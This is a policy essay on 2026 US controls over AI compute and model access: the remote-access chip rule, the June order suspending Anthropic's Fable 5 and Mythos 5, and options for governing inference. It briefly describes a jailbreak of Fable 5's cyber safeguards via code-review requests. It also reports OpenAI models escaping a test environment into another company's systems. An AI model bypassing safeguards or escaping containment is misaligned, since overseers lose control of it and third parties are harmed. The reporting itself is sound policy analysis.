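The Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide in its last days in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into tiers, with close allies such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom at the top. Many other countries got a national allocation of computing power, though approved companies could get their own allocations, according to the bureau's guidance. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, faced the tightest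 limits.

The Diffusion Rule only partly covered renting. According to JD Supra, buyers of certain exports to the top tier of countries had to promise not to transfer the chips outside that tier, including by renting out access. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of some advanced closed models.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. Companies were then unsure which older requirements still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this left an opening for about a year, during which an unknown number of chips may have gone to Chinese companies outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed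 that the 2023 requirement still applied, though data centres didn't have to stop using chips they already had.

Congress was working separately on legislation to cover rented chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over access to controlled chips through the internet. In May, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the bill had bipartisan support but faced objections from industry groups and foreign governments.

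In November, the administration acted under an export law from 2018 instead. Its new rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two easily confused licence requirements, one about who uses a data centre and the other about which country the chips go to.

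| | Data-centre requirement | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand |
| When a supplier needs a licence | The data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | The supplier sends advanced chips to one of the five countries |
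| Main problem it addresses | Renting | Smuggling |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter reports the shipments |

The data-centre requirement applies to the shipment of the chips and doesn't directly ban a Chinese company from logging in to a server. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide that much computing power to these companies. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS decides applications case by case.

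The United States can influence data centers in other countries through its export law, which covers many chips made abroad with American technology and continues to apply after the first sale. Morrison Foerster notes that putting a covered chip into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt the chip.

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. It needs a licence because 1,000 is above the threshold. It wouldn't need one to rent out only 500, but a supplier would still need a licence to send it more chips because the company is in Malaysia. An American cloud company could import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it would still need one to rent 1,000 H100s to the Shenzhen company.

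The rule counts data centres as one if their operator connects them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. An operator that runs sites in Malaysia and Thailand as one service therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 500 of a tenant's chips in each. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

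Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, BIS may restrict their future supplies of chips. Getting a licence may not settle whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, because the rule contains what Morrison Foerster call "contestable assertions" about this.

The exemption for recommender systems covers the programs that online shops use to suggest products and that social media companies use to choose posts. BIS considers these programs less of a threat to national security. But a tenant could also use the same chips for a language model, so an operator that relies on this exemption has to know what its tenant is running.

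The five-country requirement responds to what BIS calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the risk that chips sent to one country end up in another. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between NVIDIA and the company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Unlike smuggled chips, rented chips stay outside China, where their owner can switch them off.

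### How many chips make 12 million TPP?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP) as a measure of a chip's power. It multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Shorter numbers are easier to process, so a chip usually handles about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the length largely cancels this difference. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold by this number gives:

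12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The next table repeats the calculation for other NVIDIA chips. It uses NVIDIA's published speeds but leaves out a shortcut that raises the advertised speed for some kinds of data, because TPP excludes it.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | About 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 330 |
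| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000, depending on the type of work | About 60 to 90 |

For Rubin, the newest of these, the threshold is about one 72-chip rack. It allows fewer chips with every generation, unless BIS raises it.

Based on the power figures in Syed and colleagues' study, 758 H100s and their servers would draw about 1 megawatt, or 1% of the power used by a 100-megawatt data centre in the Carnegie model. Renting them at October's transaction price of $2.74 per GPU per hour would cost about $1.5 million a month. A small startup is unlikely to reach the threshold, but a company that trains large models would easily exceed it.

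The new threshold is also lower than a comparable one in the Diffusion Rule, which let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) under an exemption for small orders, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The two limits aren't equivalent, because the older one applied to annual purchases and the new one applies to the computing power a data centre provides.

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each company's use or to several companies' combined use, which could matter a lot to operators. BIS's summary of the rule refers to large volumes of computing power for "companies", while its longer explanation refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, their combined use exceeds the threshold but no single company's does, so a cautious operator would add them together.

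### Does buying tokens count?

It is unclear whether the rule covers a Chinese company that buys tokens from a model service instead of renting chips. BIS mentions cloud computing but not the sale of tokens in its summary and statement of purpose, and there are reasonable arguments for both readings.

BIS words the requirement broadly, to cover "direct or indirect access" to computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a company. A firm that sends a prompt to a hosted model uses the chips indirectly, and the data centre provides computing power for it. BIS also wants to limit the computing power available for "training or running" advanced models, and a firm that buys tokens is paying someone to run one.

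On the other hand, BIS measures access in TPP, which describes chips, and a token buyer isn't assigned particular chips. The rule's summary emphasises stopping companies from training advanced models, which a token buyer can't do on the provider's chips. The Wiley alert also finds that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but doesn't fully overturn it, so letting someone use software remotely, without downloading it, may still not count as an export.

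The narrower reading seems more natural for ordinary token purchases, and even under the broader one, few customers would buy enough tokens to matter. If a provider sells about 1.9 million output tokens per chip each hour, as in Kingsley's model, 758 chips would supply about a trillion a month, roughly 5,000 times the number of output tokens for the software company in the earlier pricing example.

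The question is harder when a customer reserves capacity. With provisioned throughput, the provider could estimate the TPP it sets aside for one customer. A large reservation for a Chinese company looks much more like renting chips, so it would be risky for a provider to assume the rule didn't apply.

The rule applies more clearly to Chinese developers that sell their own models abroad. Suppose Moonshot rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore to run Kimi K3 for customers in Kenya. The customers are buying tokens, but Moonshot is renting the chips, so the data centre needs a licence. If Amazon runs the same model on its own chips for the same customers, it isn't providing computing power to Moonshot. The rule may therefore shift sales of Chinese models from their developers to American hosts without reducing how much people use the models.

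Congress could settle the question, but its definitions would matter. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. Anthropic already refuses customers under Chinese ownership, so the answer matters most for companies that host open-weight models.

### Effects on Southeast Asia and Chinese developers

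The rule is too new for reliable evidence on prices. In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that such restrictions could mean more compliance work for cloud companies and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

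Chip rents in the region could fall at first. A data centre that loses its Chinese tenants still has the chips, and rents were already falling in late 2026. *Who Pays for Thinking?* puts the cost of a chip that is busy 90% of the time at $1.90 per useful hour. If the operator lost a third of its business, the chip would be busy 60% of the time and each useful hour would cost about $2.85, which is more than October's market price. Because idle chips earn nothing, the operator would probably cut prices to attract other customers.

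Later, the rule could reduce capacity and raise prices. Local companies in the five countries now need a licence for new chips, while American cloud companies there can avoid that requirement by having their shipments reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly, which is a small burden compared with waiting for a licence. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay reduces an American data centre's value by about 1.8%. If licensing delayed a Malaysian company by as long, its American competitors would gain a similar advantage, and customers might have fewer sellers to choose from.

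The largest expected effect on Chinese developers is slower development of new models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres. That is a worst case, since BIS may approve some licences. A delay in training wouldn't affect models Moonshot has already published, such as Kimi K3.

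### Will the controls hold?

Supporters of the rule reasonably argue that if it is dangerous for a Chinese company to own 10,000 advanced chips, it is probably also dangerous for the company to rent them for three years. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and warns that the computing power could help develop weapons or support cyber-espionage.

The same argument applies to data centres in the United States, which the rule leaves out. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in December that Chinese companies could still use NVIDIA chips in the United States, and that the Commerce Department had allowed this under both Biden and Trump. A chip sold to a data centre in Virginia doesn't leave the country, so export controls on shipments don't apply. American authorities can inspect that data centre more easily than one in Malaysia, which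 is a reason to treat the two differently. But a Chinese company that trains a model in Virginia gets the same model as it would in Malaysia, and could take the weights home unless another rule prevented it.

Critics worry about harm to American companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably slow military and AI development by foreign adversaries, but expects them to limit American innovation too. The November rule could have a similar effect if lost sales leave American chip companies with less money for research. Chinese companies might also buy Chinese chips instead, which would help NVIDIA's competitors improve.

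The rule is also hard to enforce. An operator may see that a customer is a Dubai company with a clean record but not learn that its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The rule requires thorough checks on customers, including their direct and indirect owners, but a small data centre is less equipped to do these than a large cloud company. The United States also needs help from other governments. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, which may encourage cooperation but could also make American chips seem a less reliable purchase.

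The threshold is probably easier to evade for inference than for training. Chips training a large model have to exchange data constantly, so splitting the job among many small sites is slow and difficult, but copies of a finished model can run separately. A Chinese company could rent 500 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, run its model on all 5,000, and send each request to whichever site was free. Every operator would be under the threshold unless BIS decided that the customer's software linked the sites.

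The way the administration made the rule could also cause problems. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule took effect before the public could comment, and the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS could use the comments to clarify whether tokens count and whether to add separate customers together, but existing services have only about four weeks after that date to get their licences.

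## Can a government decide which foreigners may use a model?

A government can cut foreigners off from a model if it has power over the developer. The United States did this in June 2026, when it required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone for nearly three weeks. The order's legality is unsettled because US officials hadn't previously treated using software over the internet as an export. Other countries can prepare for another such order, but only a binding promise from the US government would have kept these two models available to them.

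### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a review could take up to 30 days, and the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group in Project Glasswing could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found and reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

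The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer put the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its older models stayed available.

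| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues to overturn the order |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models |
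| 1 July | Access begins to return |

The partners approved on 26 June were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first, though only to organisations the government had chosen.

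Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own services, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those platforms. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

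### How serious was the flaw?

The letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the administration issued the order as a last resort.

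Anthropic disagreed about the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that officials had described only one narrow bypass, and only verbally. The bypass was to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic added that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

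When Anthropic later repeated the tests in Amazon's report, several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, blocking foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from them, because they could have used a Chinese model instead.

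The government still had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept Mythos 5's abilities from the public. A bypass that produced minor results might have led to a more serious one within days. That is a better argument for a short pause than for a restriction by nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The order cut off American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't block foreigners alone.

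Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That makes it less likely that the government cared only about Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

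### The letter and the deemed export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the usual public comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters often come before a broader public rule.

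The June letter was much broader, since it applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown identify two legal grounds for it:

- **Emerging technology:** a 2018 law lets the department set interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence:** export regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

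The second ground fits a worldwide order poorly, because most foreigners have no connection to those countries' intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about users with such a connection, but finds no precedent for applying this provision to everyone. The first ground isn't tied to particular countries, so it gives the government a better argument for the order's scope.

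The department relied on the idea of a deemed export to cover foreigners inside the United States. Suppose an American company shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer who works in its Texas office on a temporary visa. The design hasn't left Texas, but the law treats this as an export to India. If the engineer were a permanent resident, the company wouldn't need a licence, because the rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

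### Is using a model an export?

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Indian engineer sees the chip design, but someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

Weights are the clearest case, because anyone who has them can run the model. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might need to fix the flaw.

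A model's outputs could also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The user clearly receives the code, so the developer has released something. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the June letter controlled the models themselves and didn't identify any dangerous outputs. Since outputs such as help with a tax return aren't weapons technology, the argument about outputs could justify blocking all foreigners only if Anthropic couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

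Under BIS's opinions on cloud services, using software remotely isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. In 2016, BIS added that potential access alone doesn't count as a release of technology.

The government's best reply may be the risk of distillation. If a Chinese company could copy much of Fable 5 by collecting enough of its answers, giving the company access could amount to releasing the technology gradually. Anthropic has often warned about such copying, which helps the government's argument.

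Harvard Law Review argues, by comparison with ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn every question to a model into an export. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the version that computers run. Sharing object code doesn't count as a release, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison isn't exact, because distillation may be easier to do on a large scale, but it fits the existing rules better than the government's position does.

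According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the House bill on rented chips would also let BIS control remote access to American software and other technology when its use might seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power. The bill is fairly weak evidence of that, since legislators also pass laws to remove doubt about existing powers, and BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence.

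Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, argued in its lawsuit that the order went beyond what the law allows. The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving the court little time to decide. The November rule on rented chips avoids the same dispute because it requires a licence to ship the chips rather than for a customer to use them.

### Why the server's location made no difference

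The June order depended on who was using the model, so a foreign user couldn't avoid it by sending requests to another region. The table shows how the order, as Anthropic described it, applies to four users.

| User | Where the chips are | Did Anthropic need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan accountant in Nairobi | Frankfurt | Yes |
| A Kenyan accountant in Nairobi | Virginia | Yes |
| An Indian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa | Virginia | Yes |
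| An Indian engineer in Seattle with US permanent residence | Virginia | No |

Customers therefore could not protect their access by restricting inference to the United States, which normally costs 10% more, or by keeping data in Europe to satisfy a residency rule. Customers who bought the models through cloud companies also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic as the supplier.

To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship and immigration status. A network address shows neither. A foreign passport shows citizenship, but not whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States. Anthropic was checking identity documents for only some users.

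Business accounts are harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that employees can reach a model through internal tools, automated agents and other programs that send it requests. Suppose an American law firm has 200 staff, 12 of them foreign nationals, and all of them use a document program that runs on Fable 5. Anthropic may see only one account. The firm would have to identify the 12, block them in the program, and stop it from sending their documents to Fable 5 in the background. Cloud companies would need similar controls for their customers.

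Even a very accurate system would wrongly clear some users. If Anthropic had 100 million foreign users and its checks made this mistake for one in a thousand, 100,000 people would have access without a licence. The November chip rule applies only above a threshold, which exempts small users, but the June order covered even a single user asking a single question.

Checking organisations is more practical. The exemption of 26 June named trusted partners and included their foreign staff, so those partners didn't have to sort employees by nationality. That approach can work for Mythos 5, which has few customers, but it would be very difficult for a public model like Fable 5.

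### What other countries can do

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), Woodward and Rogoyski consider what countries without a leading AI developer can do about this risk. They argue that few such countries could afford to build their own frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a competitive developer has to keep buying newer chips. They recommend a mix of cheaper measures, including access guarantees, local control of inference, open-weight models and shared capacity.

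The June events are a useful but mild test of these measures. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and most could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. Losing a model that a hospital or bank had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

#### Access guarantees

A government could negotiate an agreement with the United States that included published reasons for restricting a model, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation if access ended. Of the four measures, only this one could have kept Fable 5 itself available abroad.

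It would also have been hard to obtain. On 16 June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relayed a report that the administration wouldn't make an exception for the other G7 countries. The first exemptions went to American organisations. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order wasn't a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and Americans lost access too, which supports this. But consulting allies would be useful even if the United States didn't intend to harm them, because they could explain an order's effects before it began.

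Guarantees can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its technology partnership with the United States. A country might still not trust a guarantee, since an agreement made by one US president may not bind the next. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation, for which Europe built its own system, Galileo, although it was allied with the United States, which controlled GPS.

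#### Local control of inference

A country can build data centres under its own control for government work and critical services such as power and water. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. This would help if a foreign cloud company withdrew its service, but it wouldn't have restored access to Fable 5, because the country wouldn't have had the model's weights.

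A country can have chips and still lose access to a model. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing and already has a powerful supercomputer in Bristol, but British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

A government could try to license a closed model and keep a copy in its own data centre. The June letter also covered exports of the model itself and transfers within a foreign country, so the United States could have ordered Anthropic to stop supplying or updating the model. The copy might have kept working, but Anthropic would first have had to trust that government with its most valuable asset.

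#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model can keep running after its developer or a foreign government withdraws support. A government that wants this backup should store the weights itself, since a hosting company could also stop offering the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests in which important services switch to the backup.

This would have worked well in June for everyday tasks. Kimi K2.7 could even find the flaws in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's tests. But it would have been a weaker substitute for Mythos 5 in the most advanced cyber defence work. In July, British and American government testers compared the newer Kimi K3 with leading closed models with their safeguards switched off.

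| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the program's execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the simulated attack, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Running the model also takes many chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. At October's rent of $2.74 per H100-hour, 64 chips would cost about $128,000 a month, although newer chips or the fast connections between them could raise the cost. Most governments could afford that, but a single copy of the model wouldn't serve a whole country.

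The supply of new open-weight models isn't guaranteed. China could stop its companies from publishing them, and in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Neither government could remotely disable a copy already stored in Nairobi, but that copy would gradually fall behind newer models. Restrictions on American models may encourage more countries to accept this risk. Rasser (2026) warns in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that unpredictable shutdowns push users and governments towards Chinese models.

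#### Shared capacity

Several countries can pay for a data centre together, as the EU plans to do with sites of about 100,000 chips each. This helps small countries that can't afford enough chips or staff on their own. In June, a shared centre couldn't have run Fable 5 either, but it could have run an open-weight substitute.

Sharing backup chips saves less in an emergency than in normal use. In Kingsley's model, the saving from pooling depends on customers needing chips at different times. If an American order disabled a model everywhere, all the members would need the backup on the same day. The correlation between their demand would be close to 1, and at 1 the formula gives no saving in spare capacity. Members would have to agree in advance whose hospitals, power companies and government offices came first, or pay for enough chips to serve them all.

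### Rules since June

No government appears to have published a standing rule on which foreigners may use frontier models, but the United States has an informal system. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, cited two people who said the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied approving private companies' releases. But when the restrictions on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to GovCon Wire.

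In August, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of certain advanced models but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, writes that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A bank in Kenya therefore can't check whether the framework might affect the next model it uses. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

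In November, BIS removed the one export classification specifically for model weights. The classification came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule and covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips, so the change affects weights more than hardware.

The powers used in June remain, because the letter to Anthropic relied on provisions other than the Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification with technical criteria that applied to every developer. Foreign customers could then see which models were at risk. Until it does, the control list has no specific entry for weights, but another letter could immediately stop a developer from copying a model to Frankfurt.

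## Should the geography of cheap inference be governed?

Safety laws can apply to a model wherever it runs, because they can depend on who trained it or where a company sells it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both work this way, so a company can't easily escape them by moving its servers. Pollution, water use and strain on the grid, however, depend on where the servers are. People who disagree about whether to govern where inference runs therefore often want to control different things. Governments could also change the price directly, but some of these measures would hurt the customers they were meant to help.

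### Five answers

#### Leave it to the market

Regional price differences may leave little for governments to correct. Production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries in Lokshin's trade model, and most customers can avoid the regional premium by accepting global routing. Sharing chips between continents cut costs by 25% in one set of tests, and a rule that fixed where inference runs would prevent it. The trade association CCIA similarly argues that the EU's proposed cloud act would fragment the market. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor a larger role for governments than CCIA does, but they too expect capital and trade to drive much of the building without central direction.

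Market prices leave out some of the harm that inference causes. Syed and colleagues estimate that an hour of chip time causes about 1.3 kilograms more carbon dioxide emissions in India than in Kenya. If companies had to pay $100 per tonne, the difference would be about $0.13, or 5% of what it cost to rent an H100 for an hour in October. A government could charge for these emissions and still let companies choose where to build.

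#### Control who uses it

Anthropic's ownership rule and the US order of June 2026 both depended on who the customer was. The reasoning is that a criminal gets the same help from a server in Virginia as from one in Malaysia, and that a rule about Malaysia also burdens every harmless customer there.

Checks on customers can't prevent harm that customers don't cause, such as the accident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several of its models had got out of what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, including the decision to run the models with reduced safeguards. They argue that regulators focus on the terms on which companies release models and pay too little attention to how companies deploy them.

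#### Set standards for host places

A government can send inspectors into data centres in its own country, but normally not into those abroad. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help determine whether advanced AI causes a global catastrophe, partly because companies may train models in data centres there. They cite research that estimated that between 325 and 1,400 data centres were large enough for an AI supercomputer, and inspectors could cover that many.

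This argument is mostly about training. A finished model can run in a much smaller building, so a standard for inference would have to cover many more sites or leave most of them out. It could still address problems at the building itself, such as water use, backup generators and theft of model weights.

If only one country adopts strict standards, it may lose investment to its neighbours. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others to certify whole jurisdictions. Certification would be effective only if buyers, or their governments, refused services from uncertified jurisdictions.

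#### Guarantee affordable access

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. One full attempt cost about £65. If attacks become that cheap, a country that can't use similar models to find its own weaknesses is at a disadvantage. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, so nearly every other government depends on their permission for access.

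The danger lies more in the future than in the present. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that basic failings, such as unpatched software, still account for most successful break-ins. A poor country might therefore protect itself more cheaply by fixing these failings first.

There is also an economic case. Lokshin cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could leave developing countries behind. Lokshin also cites research that separates a "Compute North", which has chips suited to training, from a "Compute South", which has only chips suited to inference. Countries in the Compute South could run an open-weight model at home but would depend on others to train the next one.

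Guaranteeing access and guaranteeing a low price solve different problems. If a Kenyan school can't afford a model, a treaty that stops the United States from cutting off access won't help. A discount is no use to a hospital whose supplier has to switch the model off.

#### Coordinate among allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build and govern AI infrastructure together. In 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power, China had 14%, and the EU had less than 5%. But the United States generates less than half as much electricity as China. Together, the United States, its major allies and India generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone, well ahead of China.

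The coalition would be a loose network with no formal organisation. Its members could:

- speed up security reviews of one another's investments in data centres
- accept one another's safety tests, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat them in each country
- agree on how to tax AI, so that they don't undercut one another
- give members easier access to advanced chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, but through negotiation with allies

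Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the influence host countries could have to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They argue that even a country or bloc with a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power could cause serious harm by threatening to switch it off. They would prefer the computing power to be in democracies, and advise the United States not to rely too heavily on the Gulf. The region faces a risk of war, and its states together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than half as much as India.

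In their model, a data centre in the UAE is worth only 3.5% more than one in the United States, so choosing allies over the Gulf wouldn't cost much. Trust between the allies is a bigger problem. In June 2026 the United States reportedly refused to exempt G7 countries from its order on Anthropic's models, and a French minister may not want to depend on an American-led coalition after that.

The effect on safety is also uncertain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to neglect safety. They say the aim is to shift relative progress rather than speed up AI overall, but most of their advice to individual governments is about building faster. If China responded by building faster too, the lead might not grow, and both sides would have less time for precautions.

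### Would weak rules attract inference?

A regulatory haven is a place that attracts companies because its rules are weaker. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman warned in 2023 that a single badly governed country or company could undermine AI governance everywhere. Abungu and colleagues quote this warning and add that governments in poorer countries are often more desperate for investment and so more likely to offer cloud companies large incentives.

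A haven works only if a company can escape the rule by moving its servers, the move saves more than it costs, and the company's customers accept the new location.

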